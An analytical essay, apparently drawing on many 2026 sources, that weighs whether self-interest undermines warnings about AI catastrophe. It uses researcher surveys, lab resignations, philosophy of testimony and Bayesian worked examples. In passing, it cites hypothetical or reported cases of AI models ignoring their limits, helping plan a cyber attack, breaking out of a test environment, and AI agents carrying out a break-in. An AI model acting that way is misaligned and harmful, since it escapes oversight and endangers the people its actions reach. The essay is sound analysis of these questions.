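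Motivated reasoners look much like careful people when judged by when they gave their warnings and what they sacrificed to do so. These two tests are therefore better at exposing liars than at exposing people who have persuaded themselves.

### Did the belief come before the reward?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the company leaders who now warn about AI were already doing so before they had AI companies. His earliest example is a 62-page record of a debate on 27 October 2013 between Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Yudkowsky's group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the record, which describes Amodei as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. OpenAI was founded two years later, and Anthropic more than seven years later. But the debate is weaker evidence than a public warning would be, because its subject was the institute's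 strategy, and someone can argue about how to work on a danger without thinking it is large.

Amodei's statements from 2017 are more useful because they resemble what he proposed in 2026. Then an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI form a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Critics of Amodei's September essay point out that a joint slowdown suits whoever is ahead, but in 2017 he wanted cooperation on behalf of a young non-profit with no sales lead to protect. This account depends on Hedley's memory, and Hedley now helps run Guidelight, one of the groups that The Stanford Review linked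 to EA.

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he asked governments to regulate it. Alexander notes that this was ten months before Altman started OpenAI, but emails that emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show Altman proposing an AI laboratory to Musk by May 2015. A cynic could read the post as preparation for the company, although it would be odd to prepare for a business by asking governments to regulate it.

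Musk said in 2014 that people were "summoning the demon" with AI, which he called the biggest existential threat. Alexander says Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time, which isn't quite right, because Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it and in another AI company, Vicarious. He said he invested to keep an eye on the technology. The investments make his warning a less clear example of a sincere one, but he had little to gain from frightening people about companies he had backed.

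Ordinary safety researchers had much less money in those years. After a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, Musk agreed to donate $10 million to the field. The Future of Life Institute spent most of it on a first round of grants, which gave about $7 million to 37 research teams. That averages under $200,000 a team, and the money had to cover students and university overheads as well as salaries. Yudkowsky had worked on the problem for more than a decade by then. Grants are only a rough guide to earnings, but American charities report their officers' pay in public tax filings. A critic could therefore compare the early salaries at Yudkowsky's institute with what programmers nearby earned.

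People who chose AI safety when it was poorly funded probably didn't choose it for the money. They may still have wanted to be important, which is easier in a field of fifty people than in one of fifty thousand. We also can't infer much from their history about the many researchers who joined after the large donors did. A leader who formed his belief honestly in 2013 can still use it to sell something in 2026.

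### Do people without the incentive agree?

Alexander's main evidence about outsiders is a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The project ran it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but that can't be right, since the same page gives 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey.

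In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly describes the nearly identical 2023 survey, a second version covered only disasters resulting from people's inability to control AI, and a third covered only the next 100 years. Each respondent received one of the three versions at random.

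Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The average estimate was about 18%. 72% wanted more or much more safety research. Few respondents are likely to work for frontier developers, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts used. So the belief that AI could go catastrophically wrong is common well beyond the companies and non-profits that critics accuse of profiting from that belief.

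These researchers do not all agree with the advocates about what to do. When asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. About 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

Only 10% of the invited researchers replied, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. If only 30% of those invited would have given a probability of 10% or more, that group would have had to reply about 2.4 times as often as their colleagues (roughly 17% against 7%) to produce the survey's figure of 51%. That difference is large but not impossible.

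AI Impacts has some evidence against a bias of this size. The invitation to its 2023 survey mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not danger, and about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Researchers who had hardly considered the question probably did not join the survey to promote an opinion about it.

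Selection might also skew the survey results the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

### Objections to the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several researchers' objections to the 2023 survey, most of which also apply to the later one. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers suspect that this influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He complained that many were written from the point of view of people who expect doom, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one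 day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would kill everyone.

Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments, and that her colleagues held more varied opinions than people think. AI Impacts adds that funding for this work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. That answers the charge of slanting the results to win a grant, but not the concern that funders choose which questions researchers ask. Money may have been easy to find because the funders wanted to know about extinction.

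Dietterich's complaint about assumptions is fair for some questions but doesn't apply to the extinction question, which refers to "future AI advances" without requiring respondents to assume anything about their abilities. A more serious problem is that framing can easily change the answers. AI Impacts acknowledges one study in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this would happen often. Even so, the survey is better evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously than that they have a settled estimate of 10%.

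Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Including them might have lowered the figures, because many ethics researchers are sceptical of talk about extinction.

### Other surveys and other outsiders

A British team got a very different result by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers, in the summer of 2024, which one thing worried them most about AI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Malicious use came first, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, though another 4% named alignment and control. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities of extinction treats guesses as expert knowledge and hides how varied opinion is.

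The two results are compatible. A driver who thinks he has a 10% chance of a fatal crash this year might still name money as his biggest worry, although that would raise doubts about how seriously he takes the 10%. The British survey also had a lower response rate. Its stated rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses analysed came from about 4% of the people invited.

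*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey by another team, found that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted safety to have higher priority. It defined safety broadly enough to include making systems "more robust", which few engineers would oppose. The figure in AI Impacts' 2016 survey was 47%, so support for safety research had probably begun to grow well before the alarm of 2023.

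Surveys of people who already work on AI risk are much weaker evidence of what outsiders think. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Only 4% of them worked for frontier developers, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but nearly all had spent at least two years working on AI risk. The threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below extinction. An audience can be even less representative. At a public event at Harvard described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people arrived with a median estimate of about 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment, ten times that of AI researchers in 2023.

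Agreement between insiders and outsiders also varies with the question. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company staff about explosive growth. Motivated reasoning could explain this gap, since company staff have more reason to think their work is momentous. They have also used models that the academics haven't seen, which could explain it too. Krueger runs a non-profit that works on large-scale AI risks.

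Forecasters with no career in AI have been far less worried. IDM mentions a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, a figure that came from the tournament's AI specialists. Its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38%. They had little to gain either way, so their scepticism counts against the warnings, although they made these forecasts in 2022 and underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

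Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Bengio, a professor in Montreal, began campaigning the same year. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which was true of Hinton only after he resigned. Bengio has since founded a safety organisation with money from some of the field's usual donors, but he was already warning people two years earlier.

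### Do advocates pay a price for speaking?

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Alexander says that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat within weeks, after journalists reported it, so Kokotajlo seems to have kept his shares. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he had good reason to expect the loss when he made it. The agreement would only have stopped him from criticising OpenAI, so he was risking the money to stay free to do that, as he says he wanted to. He now thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone. Alexander is not a neutral witness, since he helped write *AI 2027*, the scenario that made Kokotajlo famous.

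Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had vested, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars by doing so. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his statement that the warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone down their fears for the press. Anybody running a marketing stunt would also deny it, so giving up the shares is much better evidence of his sincerity than the denial.

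If Coxon had wanted money as well as attention, he could have waited to resign until his shares vested, since he would have had a large audience at any point that autumn. But a person who cared only about fame might have chosen the same week, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and reporters were looking for stories about it.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants faster development, replied that Coxon belonged to an organised network. The publicity Coxon had arranged in advance gives this some support. But Coxon gave up his shares whether or not he belonged to a network. If Goertzel is right, Coxon's friends may have encouraged him, promised to publicise his resignation or made him confident of finding another job. That would make his decision less lonely and perhaps less expensive than it looked, but it wouldn't make his fear false or insincere.

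Fame and later grants could make up for some of the money a researcher loses by resigning. Suppose he gives up $3 million in shares and takes a job at a safety organisation for $150,000 a year. He would need 20 years to earn the $3 million, even if he gave up no salary by leaving. A donor might give his new organisation $2 million, but most of that would pay for staff and computers. Books and speaking fees might earn him more, but few people who resign become famous, and nobody can count on it beforehand. Money is therefore a poor explanation for such resignations. Status is a better one, because a researcher who was one of thousands of employees can become someone senators invite to testify.

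Quieter resignations are useful for this reason. Zvi quotes Robert O'Callahan, who left his job working on faster and cheaper AI chips at Google because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. O'Callahan wrote that he had enjoyed the work and loved the people. He received a small fraction of Coxon's publicity and presumably gave up a good salary.

People who warn about AI and keep their jobs are harder to judge. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw this as a terrible public relations mistake, while others saw a calculated use of fear to market the company. The statement alone doesn't establish which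 reading is right, though the first would be more plausible if Anthropic had disciplined him.

In interviews published by Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also reports that her colleague Neel Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced it. An employee who wanted to keep his salary could say the same. Palisade found its 12 interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample. One of the interviewees, Jeffrey Ladish, runs Palisade.

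### Do statements change when interests change?

Altman is the clearest example of someone whose statements changed with his interests. He asked for regulation in 2015, but once OpenAI was selling products he talked less about extinction, and by 2025 he opposed a requirement for government approval before release. Either deceit or motivated reasoning would produce this change. But a sincere person might also have become less worried over those ten years, because hundreds of millions of people had used OpenAI's models without a catastrophe.

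Paul Christiano continued to warn about AI after his interests moved closer to those of an AI company. He left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, and later put the chance of doom at 50/50 shortly after AI systems reach human level. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. That week, Axios quoted him as expecting people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment. He gave no number this time, so it is hard to tell whether his estimate had changed. OpenAI may also have wanted a board member with a reputation for worrying, so the warning may not have conflicted with his new role.

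Statements can also change because someone has become free to make them. Hinton began to warn the public as he left Google, so his statements and his interests changed at the same time. The simplest explanation is that he felt freer to speak about Google's technology once he no longer worked there. A change in someone's statements is grounds for suspicion if it favours a new employer's interests, but if it goes against a former employer's interests, we may instead need to explain why the person was silent before.

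A better test would compare people who receive the same news but have different interests. AI Impacts' surveys come close to this, because most respondents are academics whose interests probably changed little between 2023 and 2024. Their median answer to the main extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. Progress in AI can apparently make people more worried without giving them anything to gain. However, different people answered in the two years, and a smaller share of those invited replied.

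Researchers could have surveyed the same people again after the break-in at Hugging Face and compared the answers of those who own AI shares with the answers of those who don't. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 found nearly 40% in favour of slowing the most advanced systems. That is not far above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024, but the poll is too small, and its question too different, to measure the effect of the summer's events.

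### Sincere people in persuasive surroundings

A hypothetical researcher joins a safety group at 22 because its arguments impress her. For five years her friends, her colleagues and the person she marries all expect a catastrophe. She then gives up $2 million in shares to warn the public. She would easily pass three of the four tests, because she held the belief before she had any shares, gave up money to act on it, and will probably say the same thing in her next job. Yet if her friends had all been sceptics, she might have read the same papers and thought the danger remote.

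Surveying outsiders is the only one of the four tests that can detect this, but the people whom the safety community has influenced least are often those who have thought about the question least. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as the rest, so contact with the community doesn't seem to explain that figure. But their answers were quick guesses. Researchers who have thought hard about the problem have usually done so by reading and talking to the people whose judgement is in doubt.

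Alexander's early believers were not independent of one another either. Holden Karnofsky, later Amodei's brother-in-law, took part in the 2013 debate. Amodei read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts, and Altman founded OpenAI with Musk. Their shared belief would be better evidence if they had reached it separately. They may have persuaded each other with good arguments, but their sincerity doesn't show whether they did.

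### Sceptics with money in AI

The same four questions apply to people who dismiss the danger while investing in AI. Marc Andreessen published his attack on paid "doomers" in 2023, when his firm was already investing in AI companies. He has been enthusiastic about technology for most of his career, so he probably didn't invent his optimism to protect those investments. LeCun denied the danger when he worked for Meta, and he still denies it now that he runs an AI company that Alexander says is worth $3 billion. His consistency is weak evidence of sincerity, because both jobs gave him a reason to want people to stay calm.

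People with much less at stake share some of the sceptics' doubts. Dietterich and van Erven criticised the AI Impacts survey, and almost half of its respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome below 10%. The superforecasters gave extinction a very low probability. It would therefore be wrong to assume that sceptics hold their views only because they benefit from them.

AI researchers aren't neutral about the value of AI, since their careers depend on it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of them thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, against 28% of the public. The researchers may be more positive because they know more about the technology, or because it pays their salaries. Anyone who suspects safety researchers of seeing danger because they are paid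 to look for it may have similar grounds to question the benefits that the rest of the field sees.

Sceptics of AI risk rarely have to give anything up for their opinion. An investor who buys AI shares does risk money, but his investment is poor evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is, because if AI killed everyone, cash would be as worthless to him as the shares. A safety researcher who gave up a grant after deciding that the danger was small would be making a sacrifice for scepticism, much as Kokotajlo was prepared to make one for his belief that the danger was serious.

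Goertzel has a stake as well. In *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira*, Shapira debates him on his case for faster development and on his AI ventures, SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance, which has a cryptocurrency token. Goertzel expects AI to match people across most tasks by 2029 and compares aligning it to good parenting. His projects would presumably do better if the public shared this confidence than if it wanted AI stopped. The timing supports his sincerity, because he was working on such systems in the 1990s, long before the token existed. He also took part in the same early online discussions as Yudkowsky, who reached the opposite conclusion, so those discussions can't explain why they disagree.

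## Does a self-interested motive make a warning less believable?

A speaker's motive is irrelevant to an argument that listeners can check for themselves, but it matters when they have to take the speaker's word. Most warnings about AI contain claims of both kinds, so readers first have to work out which ones depend on trust.

### The case against asking about motives

If a fundraiser for a safety group says that an AI model helped a tester plan a cyber attack, what the fundraiser earns doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Rejecting the claim because a fundraiser made it would be the genetic fallacy.

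In his 1941 essay "Bulverism", which Futility Closet (2023) reprints in part, the novelist and critic C. S. Lewis describes the related mistake of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining the error. He names it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man, and the boy concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument".

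The father in Lewis's example was right about triangles. Lewis accepted looking for the psychological causes of a mistake, as long as someone had first shown that it was a mistake. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his remark that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes. Someone who says that effective altruists predict disaster because it pays has not addressed whether disaster is likely, and neither has a safety advocate who says that investors are calm because they own AI shares.

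The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the word "debunking" for discounting what people say by attributing a bias to them. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) rejects one argument for doing this, because it would let people dismiss anyone who disagreed with them, including those who knew far more, and never change their minds. The argument is that I am right, so my opponent is wrong, and since she is as clever and well informed as I am and hasn't made a simple slip, bias must explain her error.

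Scott Alexander's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), published on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, makes the more practical objection that everyone is biased all the time. Alexander points out that people could accuse him of conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, and a liberal could then ignore everything he says. Because such accusations can be made against anyone, they don't help readers decide whom to believe.

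### The case for asking

Lewis also gave the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to work through the sum rather than study his psychology. But they can only do that if they can see the accounts. If the man wants a loan and won't show them, the lender has only his word, and his wish for the money becomes relevant.

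According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers agree that the word of others is an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only way to know as much as we think we do, but they disagree about what justifies relying on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes a long dispute between reductionists, who think trust in testimony has to rest on other sources such as perception, memory and inference, and anti-reductionists, who think testimony has authority of its own.

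That dispute doesn't help much when two experts contradict each other, because any default right to believe a speaker would apply to both. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) therefore asks what evidence a novice could use to choose between them. He lists their arguments, the agreement of other experts, other experts' assessments of their competence, evidence of their interests and biases, and their past record.

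Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other reason to prefer either, she should trust the unbiased one more. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because the colleagues a novice might consult for a second opinion would have it too. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money and recognition might get into the habit of exaggerating their evidence, especially to outsiders. Critics accuse AI safety of this. But he adds that novices will find it hard to judge such an allegation when it comes from rival experts outside the field, as many AI ethics researchers are.

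### What outsiders can check

Claims about AI danger vary greatly in how much trust they require.

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| A published log of what AI agents did during a break-in | Times and commands, against the victim's own records | That the investigator left out nothing important |
| A test result for a model that anyone can use, with the method published | The result, by repeating the test | That the test measures something dangerous |
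| A company's report that an unreleased model ignored its limits | Very little until the model is released | The test, the result and the company's interpretation |
| A survey finding that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of catastrophe | The questions, the sample and the response rate | That the researchers' guesses are any good |
| One person's 80% probability of human extinction | The arguments offered, and the person's earlier forecasts | The judgement that turned those arguments into 80% |

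An accuser who responds to an investigator's evidence by citing the investigator's salary is avoiding that evidence. The same objection is fair when the claim is a forecaster's probability estimate, because a reader can follow every argument the forecaster gives and still not see why the answer is 80% and not 30%.

Even when evidence is open to everyone, usually only a few specialists can check it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways of choosing between experts, judging the issue and judging the people testifying. It calls the first extremely unpromising for novices, because training gives experts a large advantage. A voter who can't interpret a server log can still find out whether engineers at a rival company, who would like to embarrass the investigator, have read it and found a mistake.

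Goldman defends a similar shortcut. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never manages a reply, a novice may infer that the first knows more, even without following the details. He warns that polished debaters can give the same impression without knowing more.

Once a competent reader has checked an argument, knowing who made it adds little, but it still helps in judging whether the argument omits contrary evidence. A good expert is more likely to know about such evidence, and an expert with an interest may have a reason to omit it. Drug trials sponsored by companies do well on most standard checks of method and still favour the sponsor's product. Similarly, an investigator who ran 1,000 tests and published only the log of the one that ended in a break-in would mislead readers even if every entry were accurate, so an investigator's interests are a good reason to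 ask about unpublished tests.

Readers can assess a personal forecast by examining the forecaster's earlier reasoning. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* looks at how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate, used to think about a "fast take-off", in which AI goes very quickly from modest abilities to overwhelming ones. It argues that great confidence in this idea would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because the arguments had significant gaps. When people later published arguments for a slower take-off, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to that view. A reader can use this criticism to decide how far to rely on Yudkowsky's current estimates without any theory about his motives.

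### How much to discount

In probability theory, how much a motive should matter depends on how much more often a person warns when a danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100 and absent in 900.

A disinterested expert warns in 60% of the real cases and 10% of the others. That makes 60 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, so 60 of her 150 warnings are correct, and a reader who hears one should raise his belief from 10% to 40%. The general formula is:

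belief after a warning = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the reader's belief before the warning, r is the share of real dangers the expert warns about, and f is the share of false ones.

| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
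| Loses by alarm | 30% | 2% | 63% | 7% |
| Warns regardless of the facts | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The expert who gains from alarm gives 90 correct warnings and 540 false ones. Her warning is much weaker evidence than a disinterested expert's, but it still raises the reader's belief slightly, from 10% to 14%. A warning from an expert who ignores the facts would leave that belief at 10%, because it is evidence of neither danger nor safety.

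A warning would be reassuring only if the expert warned more often when there was no danger than when there was. A company might, for example, boast about the frightening power of a harmless product while its lawyers stopped it from discussing a dangerous one. But a critic would need evidence of that pattern, and showing that somebody gets paid for warnings isn't enough.

Silence from an expert with an interest in alarm is more reassuring than silence from a disinterested expert. In the table, the first lowers the reader's belief to 3% and the second to 5%. A safety group that tests a model and reports no danger has acted against the incentive its critics describe, so those critics ought to find its report especially convincing.

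Experts rarely raise an alarm when they stand to lose by it, so the warnings they give in that position are the most believable. Employees who resigned and risked valuable shares to speak come closest to this case, though fame or a new job may have offset some of their loss.

A company executive is harder to place, because alarm might attract investors or frighten them away. If the reader initially thinks an executive is equally likely to gain or lose from alarm, the right answer is about 18%, well below the midpoint of about 38% between 14% and 63%. This is because people who gain from alarm give far more warnings, so an executive who has given one is probably one of them. In 1,000 cases split equally between the two types, 315 of the 339 warnings come from the type that gains.

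These results depend on error rates that nobody has measured for AI. A financial interest is a reason to suspect that someone gives many false alarms, but it doesn't show how many. If an expert paid by a worried donor warned in 90% of cases where the danger was real and 15% of cases where it wasn't, her warning would raise belief to 40%, the same as the disinterested expert's. So an expert's record on earlier cases should count for more than a guess based on who pays her.

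### When many people agree

If a second disinterested expert with the same error rates also warns, and the two experts reached their opinions independently, the reader's belief should rise from 10% to 80%. If the second expert only repeats whatever the first one says, the reader's belief should stay at 40%.

Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his word. Goldman shows that the same is true of someone who follows the guru only some of the time, if she is just as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right. Her opinion counts separately only if she might have caught a mistake, for example by doing her own experiment or by listening to his reasons and looking for objections he had missed.

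Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that an opinion that depends on another can still add evidence. He thinks Goldman's formal argument to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he finds Goldman's examples unconvincing. At least one kind of case supports Coady. If a careful scientist checks the records of several colleagues and then follows one of them, a stranger can learn something about that colleague from her choice, even if she now agrees with everything he says. But a reader who already knows the colleague's record learns much less from it.

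For numerical estimates, there is a standard formula for how much shared influence matters. Suppose n people give equally reliable estimates, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error is no guide to another's, and 1 means that they all make the same error. If σ² is the variance of each estimate, a measure of how large its errors tend to be, the average of all n estimates has a variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ² / m. The two are equal when:

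m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten estimates whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

| Number of estimates | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

However many people take part, their estimates can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly.

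The survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 had 1,580 eligible respondents. If the errors in their estimates of extinction risk correlated at only 0.1, their average estimate would be about as accurate as that of ten independent researchers. The large sample would still help show what AI researchers believe, but not whether they are right.

Nobody knows how strongly errors are correlated among AI researchers or among safety organisations. Common funders, friends and reading lists could all raise the correlation, even if everyone is honest. Sceptics of AI risk can also share errors if they rely on the same few critics or all expect AI to develop like earlier technologies.

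### Discounting both sides

A reader who discounts only one side can reach almost any conclusion. Suppose she initially puts the probability of a danger at 10%, then hears a safety advocate warn of it and an investor deny it, each having formed an opinion independently. The advocate, who gains from alarm, has the error rates in the table above. The investor, who gains from calm, gives reassurance in 90% of cases where there is no danger and 60% of cases where there is. A disinterested expert would do so in 60% and 10% of those cases, respectively.

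| How the reader treats the two speakers | Belief in the danger after hearing both |
|---|---|
| Trusts both as disinterested | 10% |
| Discounts only the advocate | 3% |
| Discounts only the investor | 31% |
| Discounts both | 10% |

The reader hears the same two statements in each case, but her final belief can be ten times as high if she chooses to suspect the investor and not the advocate. In this example, treating them alike leaves her belief unchanged, so she needs evidence she can check.

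A novice can sometimes justify discounting one side more than the other. Goldman notes that both experts in a dispute often have compromising interests, but thinks a novice may take into account any difference between those interests that is more than negligible. A partner in a fund with billions of dollars in AI shares has more money at stake than a researcher on an ordinary salary. That is a reason to examine the investor's claims more closely, though it doesn't prove the investor's judgement is worse, since the researcher may care as much about his reputation as the investor does about money. Even if everyone is biased, they may not be equally biased. *Bias Defended* argues that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to keep a belief when others disagree.

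Readers can't justify using different tests for the two sides. Ballantyne discusses a man at a school music contest who insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and who turns out to be Aksel's father. Discounting his opinion seems reasonable, but it might not be fair if he were also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students. To discount someone's opinion properly, we need reason to think that a particular factor distorts judgement and that it applies to this person, and we need to have looked for anything that might counteract it.

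The counteracting factor could be a safety researcher's record of publishing reassuring results, or an investor's history of admitting when one of his companies had built something dangerous. To apply Ballantyne's test, a critic has to look for such a record on both sides.

People are bad at judging fairly whether self-interest has biased someone. Psychologists have found that most of us see bias in others much more readily than in ourselves, which they call the bias blind spot. One reason is that we judge other people by their behaviour but judge ourselves by looking inward, which doesn't reveal most biases. In one experiment that Ballantyne cites, American and Canadian students thought the US president was more biased by self-interest if they disagreed with his decision to invade Iraq than if they agreed with it. People who already think that AI is safe may likewise readily see greed in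 those who warn about it.

Ballantyne compares the blind spot to hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs pilots at high altitude. An impaired pilot may feel perfectly clear-headed, so she needs an instrument to check whether she can trust her calculations. Arguing against one's own opinion, a common remedy for bias, can backfire because people who try hard to think of opposing arguments often end up more convinced they were right.

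Consulting experts may not remove the problem either. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, suspects that often all the experts may be biased, or we don't know which of them are, and asks whether our situation is then hopeless.

Readers can sometimes judge a warning by whether experts with opposing interests agree on it. If a safety group and an investor in AI companies both say that a model broke out of its test environment, the group's wish for donations can't explain why the investor agrees. The investor is speaking against his own interest, so his admission is stronger evidence than another safety group's warning would be.

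## How do funding ties affect public trust, and what can organisations do about them?

Experiments suggest that people often trust speakers less when they know what the speakers stand to gain, though the effect varies considerably. Most of this research concerns politicians, climate scientists and drug companies, so it is only a rough guide to how the public responds to warnings about AI.

### How audiences treat interested speakers

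In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave students a speech in which a political candidate argued for protecting the environment. Some students had learned that he had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience, and others that he or his audience favoured environmentalists. When the speech went against what students expected, it persuaded them more and they thought the speaker less biased. If people judge statements about AI the same way, they already give extra credit to those that go against the speaker's interest.

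John Kotcher and colleagues tested in 2017 whether advocacy damages a scientist's credibility. They showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six Facebook posts by an invented climate scientist. Some of the posts described evidence, and others called for action. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, not when he called for limits on emissions from coal. People seem to have objected to that particular policy rather than to a scientist advocating one. The experiment didn't involve money, however, and each participant read only one post.

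*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested the effect of funding directly by asking 269 American doctors to read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed its funder as a drug company, listed it as the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or listed no funder.

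The odds that doctors would prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. But when a company had funded the trial, the odds were about a third lower than when the summary named no funder, and about half as high as when the NIH had funded it. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors rated company-funded research lower by a similar amount whether it was good or bad. A company therefore couldn't avoid this penalty by running a better trial.

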